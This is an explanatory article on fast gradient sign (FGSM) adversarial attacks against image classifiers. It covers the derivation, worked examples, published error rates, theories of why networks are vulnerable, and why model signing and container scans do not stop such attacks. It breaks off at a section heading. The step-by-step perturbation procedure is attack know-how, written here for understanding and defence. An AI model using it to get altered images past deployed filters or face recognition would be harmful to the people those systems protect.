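# Fast gradient sign attacks on deployed image classifiers and the defences applied to their inputs

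## Adversarial images and the parts of a deployed classifier

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "panda". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which pass the picture through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training on many labelled pictures sets the constants in that arithmetic, which are called weights. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), is one of the simplest ways to make one. It moves every pixel up or down by the same small amount, whichever raises the model's error.

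FGSM alters only the input image. The model file and the software around it stay as the operator installed them, so a defender who has checked only those files does not yet know how exposed the classifier is to the attack.

### From pixels to a label

A digital picture is a grid of pixels, and each colour pixel is three numbers, for red, green and blue. Files usually store each number as an integer from 0 to 255, and classifiers usually divide by 255 to get a value between 0 and 1. ResNet-50, a widely used network, takes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. PyTorch, an open-source machine-learning library, distributes trained weights for it as a set of 25,557,032 numbers in a 97.8 MB file. With one such set, the network's first guess is right for about 76% of test pictures from 1,000 categories.

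The last layer produces one raw score, called a logit, for each category. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. For example, a network with only three categories might give a picture of a panda logits of 2.0 for "panda", 1.0 for "gibbon" and 0.1 for "bear". Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, and the classifier returns "panda" because it has the highest probability.

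Training uses a single number, the loss, to measure how wrong an answer is. For classifiers, the loss is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label. Here it is 0.42. If the probability of "panda" fell to 0.10, the loss would rise to 2.30.

The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes. Each slope is the rate at which the loss rises when one of the numbers behind it rises a little. One can take those slopes with respect to the weights or with respect to the pixels, and the whole attack turns on that choice. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Lecture 11*, write training and attack as two optimisation problems over the same loss, where θ stands for the weights, x for the picture, y for its correct label and δ for the change to the picture:

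- Training: choose θ to minimise loss(θ, x, y).
- Attack: hold θ fixed and choose a small δ to maximise loss(θ, x + δ, y).

For ResNet-50, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights has about 25.6 million entries, and the gradient with respect to the input image has 150,528. Backpropagation computes both by working backwards from the loss through the layers. Inkawhich explains in *Adversarial Example Generation*, PyTorch's tutorial on FGSM, that the attack uses backpropagation, as training does, but adjusts the input instead of the weights. Computing the input gradient requires reading the weights but not changing them.

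### What counts as a small change

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) gives the usual definitions. If a classifier labels a natural picture x as l, a picture x′ close to x is an untargeted adversarial example if it gets any label other than l, and a targeted one if it gets a particular label t that the attacker chose beforehand. Targeted attacks are more demanding because they need one specific wrong label, such as the name of an employee the attacker wants to pass as. An attacker trying to get a banned picture past a filter may need only some wrong label.

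There are three common ways to measure how close two images are. L∞ (L-infinity) is the largest change to any single pixel value. L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L0 is the number of values that changed. The table shows all three measures for a grey picture of three pixels, with original values 0.50, 0.20 and 0.80 on the 0-to-1 scale.

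| Altered picture | Changes | L∞ | L2 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.53, 0.17, 0.83 | +0.03, −0.03, +0.03 | 0.03 | 0.052 | 3 |
| 0.53, 0.20, 0.76 | +0.03, 0, −0.04 | 0.04 | 0.050 | 2 |
| 0.50, 0.70, 0.80 | 0, +0.50, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

In the first row, every pixel changes by the same amount, as in an FGSM perturbation. FGSM limits the L∞ size of the perturbation to a budget ε, the most that any pixel may change. Budgets under different measures are not interchangeable. A change of 0.01 to every one of ResNet-50's 150,528 inputs has an L∞ size of 0.01 but an L2 size of about 3.9, so a "perturbation size" means little without the measure and the pixel scale.

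All three measures only roughly approximate what a person would notice. Mądry and colleagues point out that the measures don't capture small rotations and shifts of a picture. Turning a photograph by a few degrees changes many pixel values by a large amount, but hardly anyone would care.

### Adversarial examples before FGSM

The weakness is older than deep networks. The US standards institute NIST (2025) traces early instances to 1988 and to 2004 work on linear spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently found that following gradients was an effective way to produce adversarial inputs. Battista Biggio and colleagues attacked linear models, support vector machines and small neural networks. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, attacked deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial examples".

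Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change, measured by L2 norm, that would make a network assign an image to a chosen category while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. The exact minimum is hard to compute, so they approximated it with L-BFGS, an iterative optimiser, and searched for a good balance between the size of the change and the loss on the chosen label. They report that this method worked on every sample they tried. In one set of images, a network classified all the originals correctly but labelled every altered version an ostrich, with an average distortion of about 0.0065.

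Random noise reduces accuracy far less than adversarial changes do. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made handwritten digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced it to zero. The changes also carried over between networks to some extent. Digits altered to fool one small network caused a 20.3% error rate in another with a different number of units, while larger random noise caused no errors. The method also fooled simple linear classifiers, which is evidence that depth alone doesn't explain the vulnerability. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that small adversarial changes can fool most convolutional networks, the family that includes ResNet-50.

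However, L-BFGS was slow. According to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, it required too much computation for training networks on adversarial examples to be practical at the time. FGSM replaced the search with a single gradient computation.

### One picture's path through a service

A deployed classifier is more than its network. The table follows a picture through a typical service.

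| Stage | What happens | What an attacker can do | What a defender can place there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture or upload | A camera takes a picture, or a user sends a file | Send an altered file, or alter the object in front of the camera | User accounts, upload limits, physical control of the camera |
| Decoding | Software turns JPEG or PNG data into pixel values | Choose a format that preserves the perturbation | Input validation |
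| Resizing and cropping | The picture takes the size that the model expects | Allow for these steps when computing the perturbation | Input transformation |
| Normalisation | Software shifts and scales the pixel values | Allow for this step too | A detector that examines the prepared picture |
| Model | The network computes logits and probabilities | Exploit gradients from this model or a similar one | A model trained to resist attack, or a detector that examines its internal values |
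| Decision | The service acts on the label | Observe the answer and try again | Thresholds, human review, less detailed answers |

Input validation checks that a submitted file is well formed and within permitted limits. Input transformation alters the picture before classification to remove a perturbation, and a detector flags or rejects pictures it classifies as adversarial. An attacker does not always need to alter a file. NIST describes printed spectacle frames that misled face recognition, and black and white stickers on road signs that misled a sign classifier.

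The preparation steps in the middle of the table are easy to overlook, but they affect every measurement of an attack. PyTorch's standard preparation for ResNet-50 resizes the picture to 256, cuts out the central 224 by 224 pixels, rescales the values to between 0 and 1, then subtracts a fixed mean for each colour and divides by a fixed standard deviation. For a square picture, the crop discards about 23% of the resized area, so changes an attacker makes there don't reach the network. The standard deviation for red is 0.229, so dividing by it turns a change of 0.01 in a red value into one of about 0.044. Someone who applies a budget of 0.01 on the wrong scale will therefore test an attack more than four times too weak or too strong. Other services may prepare pictures differently, since there is no standard way to do it, according to PyTorch's documentation.

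### What hashes, signatures and scans establish

Operators commonly run the whole service in a container, which packages a program with the files it needs. The container starts from a container image, which is a set of files rather than a picture. *Container Image Security and Supply Chain Integrity* describes it as a layered snapshot of a filesystem, holding operating-system packages, a language runtime, libraries and application code. The model's weights may be stored in the container image or in a separate file.

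The basic integrity check is a cryptographic hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 reduces a file of any length to a short digest, and in practice nobody can produce a different file with the same digest. If today's digest matches the one on record, the bytes are the same. A signature also identifies the file's source. As *Sentry* (2025) describes Sigstore, a framework for signing software, the signer hashes the content and then signs the digest. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

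A model usually consists of several files, so the current format for signing models covers them all with one signature. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a list of every file and its hash, which is signed as a whole. To verify a model, software checks the signature, recomputes the hashes of the files on disk and compares them with the list. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, recommends doing this straight after download and ideally again just before the model loads into memory. If verification succeeds, nobody altered the files between signing and verification.

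Scans of container images address different risks from adversarial attacks. AlphaBravo's *Implementing NIST SP 800-190 Controls with Open Source Tools* lists the five named in the US government's guide to container security: vulnerabilities, configuration defects, embedded malware, secrets in clear text and untrusted images. A scanner looking for these examines packages and settings but does not measure how the classifier responds to altered pictures.

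These checks matter because attackers can tamper with stored models. In *Silent Sabotage*, Oliveira and Fiser found 8,817 container registries (the servers that store container images) open to anyone on the internet. Judging by their responses, about 70% appeared to accept uploads, though the researchers did not try to overwrite anything. Container images in the registries they analysed held 1,453 distinct AI models. In a mock-up, they downloaded a container image, extracted the model, changed some weights, repacked it and uploaded it again. A model altered this way can pass ordinary accuracy tests and misbehave only on certain inputs, but its digest no longer matches the original's. Verification also catches a model file that an attacker has swapped for malware, which Meiklejohn (2025), in *Position*, lists among the risks facing open models. Attackers have already exploited some of these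 risks.

A verified container can still serve unverified weights, as Kliukovkin (2026) shows in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*. KServe, a common platform for running models, usually downloads the weights at startup, after the cluster has finished checking the container image. Kliukovkin proposes recording the expected digest of the weights and refusing to start if the download doesn't match it. A signature alone would also accept an older model from the same signer. Hashing a 140 GB model during download added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, whereas a separate pass afterwards added 53%. Configuration files need the same protection, but *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) notes that common practice is to sign the weights or the container image and leave these files out. For an image classifier, they may include the normalisation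 constants, and changing those can spoil the predictions even when the weights are intact.

Even if an operator does all of this properly, every check passes before, during and after an FGSM attack, and every result is correct. The attacker computes the perturbation elsewhere, from a copy of the weights or from another model, and the service runs its genuine weights on a new input. No reference digest exists for a picture that the service has never received. A camera that signed its pictures would help against alteration on the way to the classifier, but not against a sticker on a road sign that it photographs.

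In NIST's terms, the attacker controls the test data, meaning the inputs at deployment, and does not need to control the model or its source code. The Coalition for Secure AI states that signing "does not inherently guarantee model performance, fairness, or robustness". A producer can attach a signed claim about robustness, such as a test score, and the signature identifies who vouches for it. The score's accuracy and its relevance to a particular attack depend on the testing.

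### What an attacker may know

Signing a model protects its integrity but does not keep its weights secret. Attackers as well as customers can download a signed model from a public site and use the signature to verify that the weights are genuine.

FGSM was designed for white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients. NIST uses the term for attacks made with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and says the main reason to study them is to test a system against the worst adversary. FGSM needs only the network's structure and weights, and enough knowledge of the preparation steps to make a perturbation that survives them.

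An attacker who lacks the weights may still have a similar model, perhaps one trained for the same task or the public model the operator's version was built from. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes a perturbation on one model and uses it against another. An attacker with neither the weights nor a similar model can send images to the classifier and study its outputs. Probabilities reveal more than labels, but NIST notes that recent methods succeed with labels or scores alone, typically in fewer than 1,000 queries.

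An attacker's knowledge of the defence is separate from their knowledge of the classifier. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three attackers of a classifier with a detector: one who is unaware of the detector, one who knows its type and how it was trained but does not have the trained detector, and one who also has its parameters. An attack made without regard to the defence is called static, and one designed with knowledge of it is called adaptive. An attacker may have a complete copy of a public model without knowing that a detector screens its inputs. A former employee may know the detector well but have only the labels returned by a model that has since been retrained. An operator who serves the published ResNet-50 weights unchanged has less reason to doubt that an attacker knows the model, since anyone can download the same file.

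## Computing an FGSM perturbation and why a small one is enough

The loss of a deep network is a complicated nonlinear function of the input pixels, so the perturbation that increases it most within a budget ε is hard to find exactly. FGSM replaces the loss with a linear approximation, which can be maximised within the same budget in a few lines of algebra.

### Deriving the formula

Write the loss as J(θ, x, y) and its gradient with respect to the picture as ∇ₓJ(θ, x, y). Call the slopes in that gradient g₁ to gₙ, one for each pixel value, and let δ₁ to δₙ be the changes the attacker makes. Close to the original picture, the loss is roughly its present value plus each change multiplied by its slope:

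J(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

This step is called linearising the loss. The present value is fixed, so the attacker only has to make the sum as large as possible. The L∞ limit allows each δ to lie anywhere between −ε and +ε, and changing one pixel uses up none of another's allowance. The attacker can therefore treat every pixel separately. Where the slope is positive, the best change is +ε. Where it is negative, the best change is −ε. Either way the pixel adds ε times the size of its slope to the loss. Putting all the pixels together gives the formula in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

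x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

The sign function turns each positive slope into +1 and each negative slope into −1, and leaves zero unchanged. The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the slopes' absolute values.

FGSM moves a pixel with a slope of 0.0001 exactly as far as one with a slope of 10, because the L∞ limit applies to each pixel separately. An L2 limit applies to the combined change across all pixels, so the attacker does best to change pixels with steeper slopes more, and the best step follows the gradient itself instead of its signs.

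For logistic regression, a linear classifier, the formula is exact, and no other change within the budget increases the loss more. For a deep network it is an approximation, which is better the closer the loss is to linear between x and x′.

### The steps in order

Inkawhich gives working code for a small network that reads handwritten digits. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the picture through the network with the weights fixed and record the output. Any random components that only training needs, such as dropout, are off.
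2. Compute the loss against the correct label. An attacker who doesn't know the correct label can use the network's own answer instead.
3. Backpropagate from the loss to the pixels and keep the gradient there.
4. Take the sign of each entry.
5. Multiply by ε and add the result to the picture.
6. Clip every value to between 0 and 1, since no pixel can be darker than black or brighter than white.

The attack needs one forward and one backward pass through the network. The attacker then runs the altered image through it again to check whether the attack worked.

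Normalisation is the step most likely to go wrong. Inkawhich's code computes the gradient on the normalised picture, then undoes the normalisation before adding the perturbation and clipping the result, so that both ε and the clipping limits apply on the 0-to-1 scale. It normalises the picture again before the final classification. Taking the gradient on the normalised scale is harmless because normalisation divides each value by a positive number, which changes the size of the gradient at each value but not its sign.

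Clipping makes some of the changes smaller than ε. For example, most pixels in an image of a handwritten digit are pure black and cannot be made darker. The clipped image is still optimal under the linear approximation, because each pixel has moved as far in the useful direction as it can. If the attacker has to save the result as an ordinary 8-bit file, saving doesn't alter the changes when ε is a whole multiple of 1/255, and ε = 1/255 corresponds to one level.

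### A four-pixel example

Logistic regression chooses between two classes. It multiplies each pixel by a weight, then adds the products and a constant b to get a score s. The probability of class 1 is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), so the model chooses class 1 when s is positive and class 0 when s is negative.

Suppose the weights are (2, −1, 3, −2), the bias b is −0.5, and the picture is (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5), which belongs to class 1. The score is 1.2 − 0.4 + 1.5 − 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.8. That gives a probability of 0.69 for class 1, so the classifier is right, with a loss of 0.37.

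For a picture of class 1, the slope of the loss at each pixel is that pixel's weight multiplied by (p − 1), where p is the model's probability for class 1. Here, p − 1 is −0.31. The table shows the attack's calculation for each pixel with ε = 0.15.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Weight | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Slope of the loss | −0.62 | +0.31 | −0.93 | +0.62 |
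| Change | −0.15 | +0.15 | −0.15 | +0.15 |
| New value | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

The new score is 0.90 − 0.55 + 1.05 − 1.30 − 0.50 = −0.4. The probability of class 1 falls to 0.40, so the classifier predicts class 0. The change to each pixel lowers the score by 0.15 times the absolute value of its weight. These absolute values add up to 8, so the score falls by 1.2 in total.

The direction of the perturbation matters even with four pixels. Of the sixteen ways to move all four pixels up or down by 0.15, only two change the predicted class. One is the FGSM pattern, and the other is the same pattern with pixel 2, which has the smallest weight, reversed.

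In the example, the score has to fall by 0.8 and each unit of ε lowers it by 8, so the label changes once ε exceeds 0.1. For any linear classifier, this threshold is the absolute value of the score divided by the sum of the absolute values of the weights, provided that clipping doesn't reduce the perturbation. Much of the later argument about why adversarial examples exist concerns this ratio.

The straight-line approximation predicted that the loss would rise by 0.37, but it actually rose by 0.54. Although the score is linear in the pixels, the loss curves upwards as the score falls. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) describes a similar upward curve, or convexity, in neural networks, which appeared around the inputs within a few passes through the training data. Where the loss is convex, the attack raises it by at least as much as the formula predicts.

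### Aiming for a chosen label

For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss on the chosen label t and moves the pixels so as to lower it:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, t))

Targeted and untargeted attacks are the same when there are only two classes, but they can differ a good deal when there are more. Take the panda picture from the previous section, with probabilities of 0.66 for "panda", 0.24 for "gibbon" and 0.10 for "bear". The slope of the loss with respect to each logit is that class's probability, minus 1 for the class whose loss the attacker is using. An untargeted step therefore pushes "panda" down with weight 0.34 and pushes "gibbon" up with weight 0.24 and "bear" up with 0.10, so most of the upward weight goes to the most likely wrong class. A step aimed at "bear" pushes "bear" up with weight 0.90 and pushes "panda" down with 0.66 and "gibbon" down with 0.24. Backpropagation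 then uses these weights to compute the gradient at each pixel, and FGSM keeps only its sign.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried something close to this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, but they started from random noise instead of photographs. A single step along the gradient of a category's probability made the network assign the noise to that category in 75.3% of attempts on average. The rate was 100% for frogs and trucks and 24.7% for airplanes. These results show that some labels are much easier to reach than others, but they do not measure how often one step would make the network label a photograph of a dog as an airplane.

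Attacks that take many steps provide better evidence of how much more an attacker must change a picture to get a chosen label. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, measured how much they had to alter pictures to succeed 90% of the time. Targeted attacks always needed larger changes than untargeted ones, and some targets needed much larger changes than others. But the attacks could succeed for every combination of starting class and target, and the extra change needed shrank as the pictures got bigger.

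### How tiny changes add up

A budget of 0.15 on four pixels visibly changes a picture. Attacks on real photographs work with much smaller budgets because photographs have so many pixels.

Suppose a linear score has n inputs, its weights have an average size of m, and each input changes by ε. If every change has the sign that helps the attacker, the score moves by ε × m × n. If the signs are random, about half the changes help and half hinder, so most of the effect cancels. The score then typically moves by about ε × m × √n when the weights are all of similar size. The table uses weights of size 0.001 and an ε of 1/255, the smallest step in an 8-bit picture.

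| Picture | Inputs | Shift with aligned signs | Typical shift with random signs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 0.0031 | 0.00011 | 28 |
| 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 0.012 | 0.00022 | 55 |
| 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 0.59 | 0.0015 | 388 |

A shift of 0.59 is enough to lower a probability from 0.57 to 0.43. A picture with a score of 0.8, like the one in the four-pixel example, would keep its label at ε = 1/255 but not at 2/255. Random noise of the same size would leave either picture's score almost unchanged, which is why a classifier can handle grainy photographs well and still be easy to attack.

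Goodfellow and colleagues call the effect "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message inside a picture. A linear model responds to whatever lines up with its weights, even when other patterns in the picture are far stronger. They also trained a network on digits with random noise of the same size as the attack added to every pixel. FGSM still caused an error rate of 86.2%, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without the noise. Training on random noise helps little because the noise almost never points in the harmful direction.

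### The original results

Most of the 2014 experiments used MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. The maxout networks in the table are neural networks in which each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. The softmax classifier is a linear model that computes one score per digit.

| Classifier | Pictures | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
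|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s and 7s only | 0.25 | 99% | not given |
| Softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, preprocessed | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

Without the attack, the logistic model misclassified 1.6% of the 3s and 7s. Under attack, the maxout networks assigned almost full confidence to their wrong answers, so an operator who relied on low confidence to detect errors would have missed most of them.

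On MNIST, a budget of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, so the change is easy to see. The justification was that nearly all the pixels are either ink or blank paper, so people can still read the digits easily. The CIFAR-10 budget of 0.1 applies to data that preprocessing had rescaled to a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it is not a tenth of the pixel range. The best-known demonstration used a much smaller change, but on a single picture, so it doesn't give an error rate. GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet's photographs of everyday objects and animals, labelled a panda a gibbon after an attack with ε = 0.007, which on that network's input scale matches the smallest step in an 8-bit picture.

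Inkawhich's tutorial shows that a small convolutional network classifies fewer MNIST test pictures correctly as ε increases. It applies the attack to all 10,000 test pictures, with ε on the 0-to-1 scale.

| ε | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy under FGSM | 98.7% | 96.3% | 90.6% | 77.9% | 55.8% | 32.5% | 16.5% |

At ε = 0.25 this network is wrong about 67% of the time, compared with 89.4% for the maxout network of 2014. Two networks that both classify clean digits well can evidently differ a lot under the same attack. The error rate at a single ε also doesn't show how unevenly accuracy falls as ε grows. This network loses about two percentage points of accuracy as ε rises from 0 to 0.05, and 22 as it rises from 0.15 to 0.20.

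Several plausible remedies failed in the 2014 tests. Twelve maxout networks voting together, which might have averaged out each network's quirks, still had an error rate of 91.1% when the attack took all twelve into account. A model trained to represent the digits themselves, and not just the differences between them, might have recognised an altered picture as unnatural, but it had an error rate of 97.5%.

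FGSM's success shows that the signs of the loss gradient at a single point contain enough information to change the answers of many kinds of classifier. It does not show that the loss is linear between x and x′, because a step can increase the loss even when the loss is quite nonlinear along the way. It also does not explain why training produces networks with so many usable gradient components. A network that resists FGSM may still be vulnerable, since iterative attacks, which take many small steps, often succeed where one large step fails.

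### Is linearity the cause?

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. Before FGSM, the usual guess was that these examples came from the extreme non-linearity of deep networks and lay in tiny pockets scattered among ordinary images, much as the rational numbers are scattered among the reals.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" attributes this vulnerability to the largely linear behaviour of neural networks. Engineers build networks from components that behave linearly most of the time, because such networks are easier to train. The most common of these, the ReLU, passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. In the paper's experiments, purely linear models were vulnerable too. As ε varied for a picture of a 4, the logits changed along nearly straight segments and the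 wrong answers held over a wide range of ε, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples occupy tiny pockets of the input space. FGSM also gave a radial basis function (RBF) network, a strongly non-linear classifier that is confident only near patterns it has learned, a 55.4% error rate on MNIST. However, the network's average confidence in its mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean pictures.

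The RBF result is weaker support than it looks. A classifier that assigns low confidence to all unfamiliar inputs will also assign low confidence to adversarial images, and the RBF classifier was too limited to generalise well. The result does show that a classifier need not be highly confident in its wrong answers.

#### The boundary-tilting objection

Tanay and Griffin (2016) raised the main theoretical challenge in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They pointed out that the score also grows with the number of pixels, provided the weights and pixel values keep the same distributions. In the ratio from the four-pixel example, the numerator (the score) and the denominator (the sum of the weights) grow together, so the budget needed to change the label stays the same.

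Enlarging the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 to 200 pixels on a side multiplied the number of pixels by 51 but gave an attacker no advantage against a linear classifier. The classifier's error rate was 2.7% at both sizes. Making it misclassify 99% of the digits required an L2 change of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones, which is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases when spread over the whole image.

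They also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. The left half of each image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignored the left half and weighted every pixel on the right equally. To change its answer, an attacker had to turn the black half past mid-grey, at which point a person would also hesitate. So a linear classifier with 10,000 inputs can have no adversarial examples, which shows that linearity and many dimensions are not sufficient to produce them.

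Their own explanation is that the boundary between the classes can be tilted. Natural pictures fill only a thin part of the space of all possible pictures. A boundary can separate the classes correctly within that part and still tilt so that it runs very close to the pictures in directions along which natural pictures hardly vary. Testing on ordinary pictures never reveals the tilt. In one calculation, the variance of the data was a million times smaller along one direction than along another. Tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle towards the low-variance direction changed the classification of only 0.2% of the data, but it brought the boundary close enough for an attacker to cross with a small perturbation.

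Tanay and Griffin's tilted-boundary account explains why good accuracy on test pictures is such weak evidence of robustness, which the linear account does not. It is also consistent with FGSM's success, because a tilted boundary can be flat, and the gradient will then point straight at it. However, they worked out the mathematics for linear classifiers, so for deep networks their account is an analogy that needs its own evidence.

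#### Newer evidence on picture size

The enlarged digits contained no new detail, since Tanay and Griffin had filled in the extra pixels by interpolation and added some noise. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues instead shrank large images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels on a side and trained separate networks at each size. They trained 192 networks in all, on pictures of vegetable seeds, food, and the output of ten AI image generators. For each network, they found the smallest mean squared change that let an iterative attack succeed on 90% of the pictures.

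Bigger pictures were easier to attack. As picture size rose from 64 to 400 pixels, the mean squared change needed to fool the most robust network fell about sixfold for food pictures and more than twentyfold for AI-generated ones. Squaring exaggerates the effect compared with ε, which measures the change itself. The square root, which gives the typical change per pixel, fell by a factor of about 2.4 for food and more than 4 for the generated pictures. For an ordinary ResNet-50 on food pictures, the typical change fell from about 0.9 of a grey level to about 0.3.

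The result shows that dimension does matter in practice, but it doesn't rescue the simple argument for why. One of the designs tested, built on a pretrained image model named CLIP, first resizes every picture to 224 by 224 pixels. Its network therefore received the same number of inputs at every picture size, while the number of pixels under the attacker's control grew. The change needed on food pictures still fell more than sixfold.

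Several mathematicians had proved that adversarial examples are unavoidable in high-dimensional spaces if the pictures of each class spread smoothly enough through the space. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated how much of the space each class fills and found that the share shrinks at least exponentially as pictures get larger. With values like those, the lower bound they checked on the probability of an adversarial example is negative, so it guarantees nothing. They leave open whether the trend comes from geometry and the data or from the way networks are built.

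#### Measuring how straight the path is

ReLU networks are piecewise linear, meaning the space of images divides into regions and the network is exactly linear within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gives a method for finding every point where a straight line crosses from one region to the next. Sotoudeh and Thakur compared how many regions per unit length were crossed by a line from a test image to its FGSM version and by a line from the same image to a randomly altered version.

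The FGSM lines crossed many regions, which contradicts the strict linear explanation, under which a picture and its adversarial version would lie in one region. They also generally crossed more regions than the random lines did. In one set of results, for normally trained networks, the median FGSM line crossed 1.36 times as many regions for its length as the random line. About a quarter of the lines showed no excess. On average, the gradients along the way differed from the starting gradient by more than 250%, so the crossings can't be dismissed as moves between regions with similar slopes.

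This rules out the idea that the network is effectively one linear function between x and x′, but not a weaker version of it. FGSM needs a step along the original gradient signs to keep increasing the loss for most of the way to x′. That can still happen when the gradient changes by 250%, because some of the change may be in its size rather than its direction. The 2014 argument requires only that the direction of the perturbation broadly agree with the gradient.

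Networks trained to resist adversarial examples crossed up to five times fewer regions than ordinary ones for the same change in the picture, which means they were more linear. This is harder to reconcile with the claim that excessive linearity makes networks vulnerable, since that claim predicts that more robust networks would be less linear. The gain from extra steps in iterative attacks is also evidence against it. If the loss were linear within the budget, one step would already be the best possible attack, and more steps would gain nothing.

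The evidence supports linearity as an explanation of why FGSM works. Many small, aligned changes to the input add up, and one gradient is often enough to choose their directions well. Linearity is at best an incomplete explanation of why classifiers are vulnerable to these changes.

### What the slopes respond to

The remaining accounts ask why a network should have usable slopes at pixels that seem to have nothing to do with the label.

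One answer is that those slopes reflect real information. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that networks rely on patterns that are highly predictive but imperceptible to people, and that small changes can easily overwrite. In their central experiment, they trained a new network on deliberately mislabelled pictures. For example, they altered a picture of a dog until an existing network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". Every label looked wrong to a person, but the new network did well on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures. Only the perturbations connected the training pictures to their labels, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that help to identify real cats. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, count this experiment among the facts any theory must explain.

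That is strong evidence that at least some adversarial changes are more than random faults in one network. It is consistent with how FGSM works, since the gradient reflects any pattern the network uses, whether or not people can see it. It also suggests that removing the weakness could reduce accuracy somewhat, because the fragile patterns are useful for classification.

Gorton and Lewis favour a different explanation, superposition. A layer often has to represent more features than it has units, so it stores them as overlapping directions, and activating one feature slightly activates others. On normal pictures few features are active at once, so the overlap does little harm. An attacker can nudge many unrelated features together so that their small effects on one target add up. This is the aligned sum from the table above, occurring inside the network.

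Tests of whether superposition causes adversarial vulnerability used toy models that squeeze 100 features into 20 units. Models with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, and training them on adversarial examples reduced the superposition. In ResNet-18, a real network, the tests showed only that robust versions had less superposition, as measured indirectly. Nobody can yet adjust superposition directly in a real network, so whether it causes the vulnerability there remains untested.

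Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) give a reason to expect overlap in ordinary image classifiers in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. ResNet-18 uses 512 numbers to distinguish 1,000 ImageNet categories, and 1,000 directions cannot all be at right angles in a space of 512 dimensions. In small linear networks, they calculated the most damaging change from the overlaps, and it closely matched the change an iterative attack found. The cosine similarity between the two (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated) was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30.

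The close match is less surprising than it looks, because in a linear network the calculated change is the gradient of the difference between two scores, which gradient attacks naturally find. The account of where that gradient comes from is more useful. Superposition and linearity are compatible explanations, since the overlaps from superposition give irrelevant inputs some weight and linearity adds up their effects. Stevinson and colleagues present superposition as sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability, and as an addition to the other explanations.

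In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) study the full set of images that a network assigns to a category. They repeatedly started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network assigned a chosen label with high confidence, then estimated the number of independent directions in which the resulting images varied. For a standard ResNet-50, images assigned to a single category varied in more than 130,000 of the 150,528 possible directions, compared with about 20 for real photographs of one category. If the images that a network classifies as "cat" fill almost the whole space, every picture of a dog has some of them close by.

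Across 18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, those with higher robust accuracy accepted a narrower range of images, though the images accepted by even the most robust network varied in about 250 directions, compared with about 10 for natural images. Salvatore and colleagues argue that fragile features alone would not explain this general narrowing. But their sampling method may produce part of the pattern. Each search begins with noise, which varies in every direction, and stops as soon as the network is confident. If small changes can fool the network, the search stops while the image is still mostly noise, so the count of directions is high. The count may therefore partly measure how easily the network is fooled, rather than explain why.

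## How the attack reaches a deployed classifier

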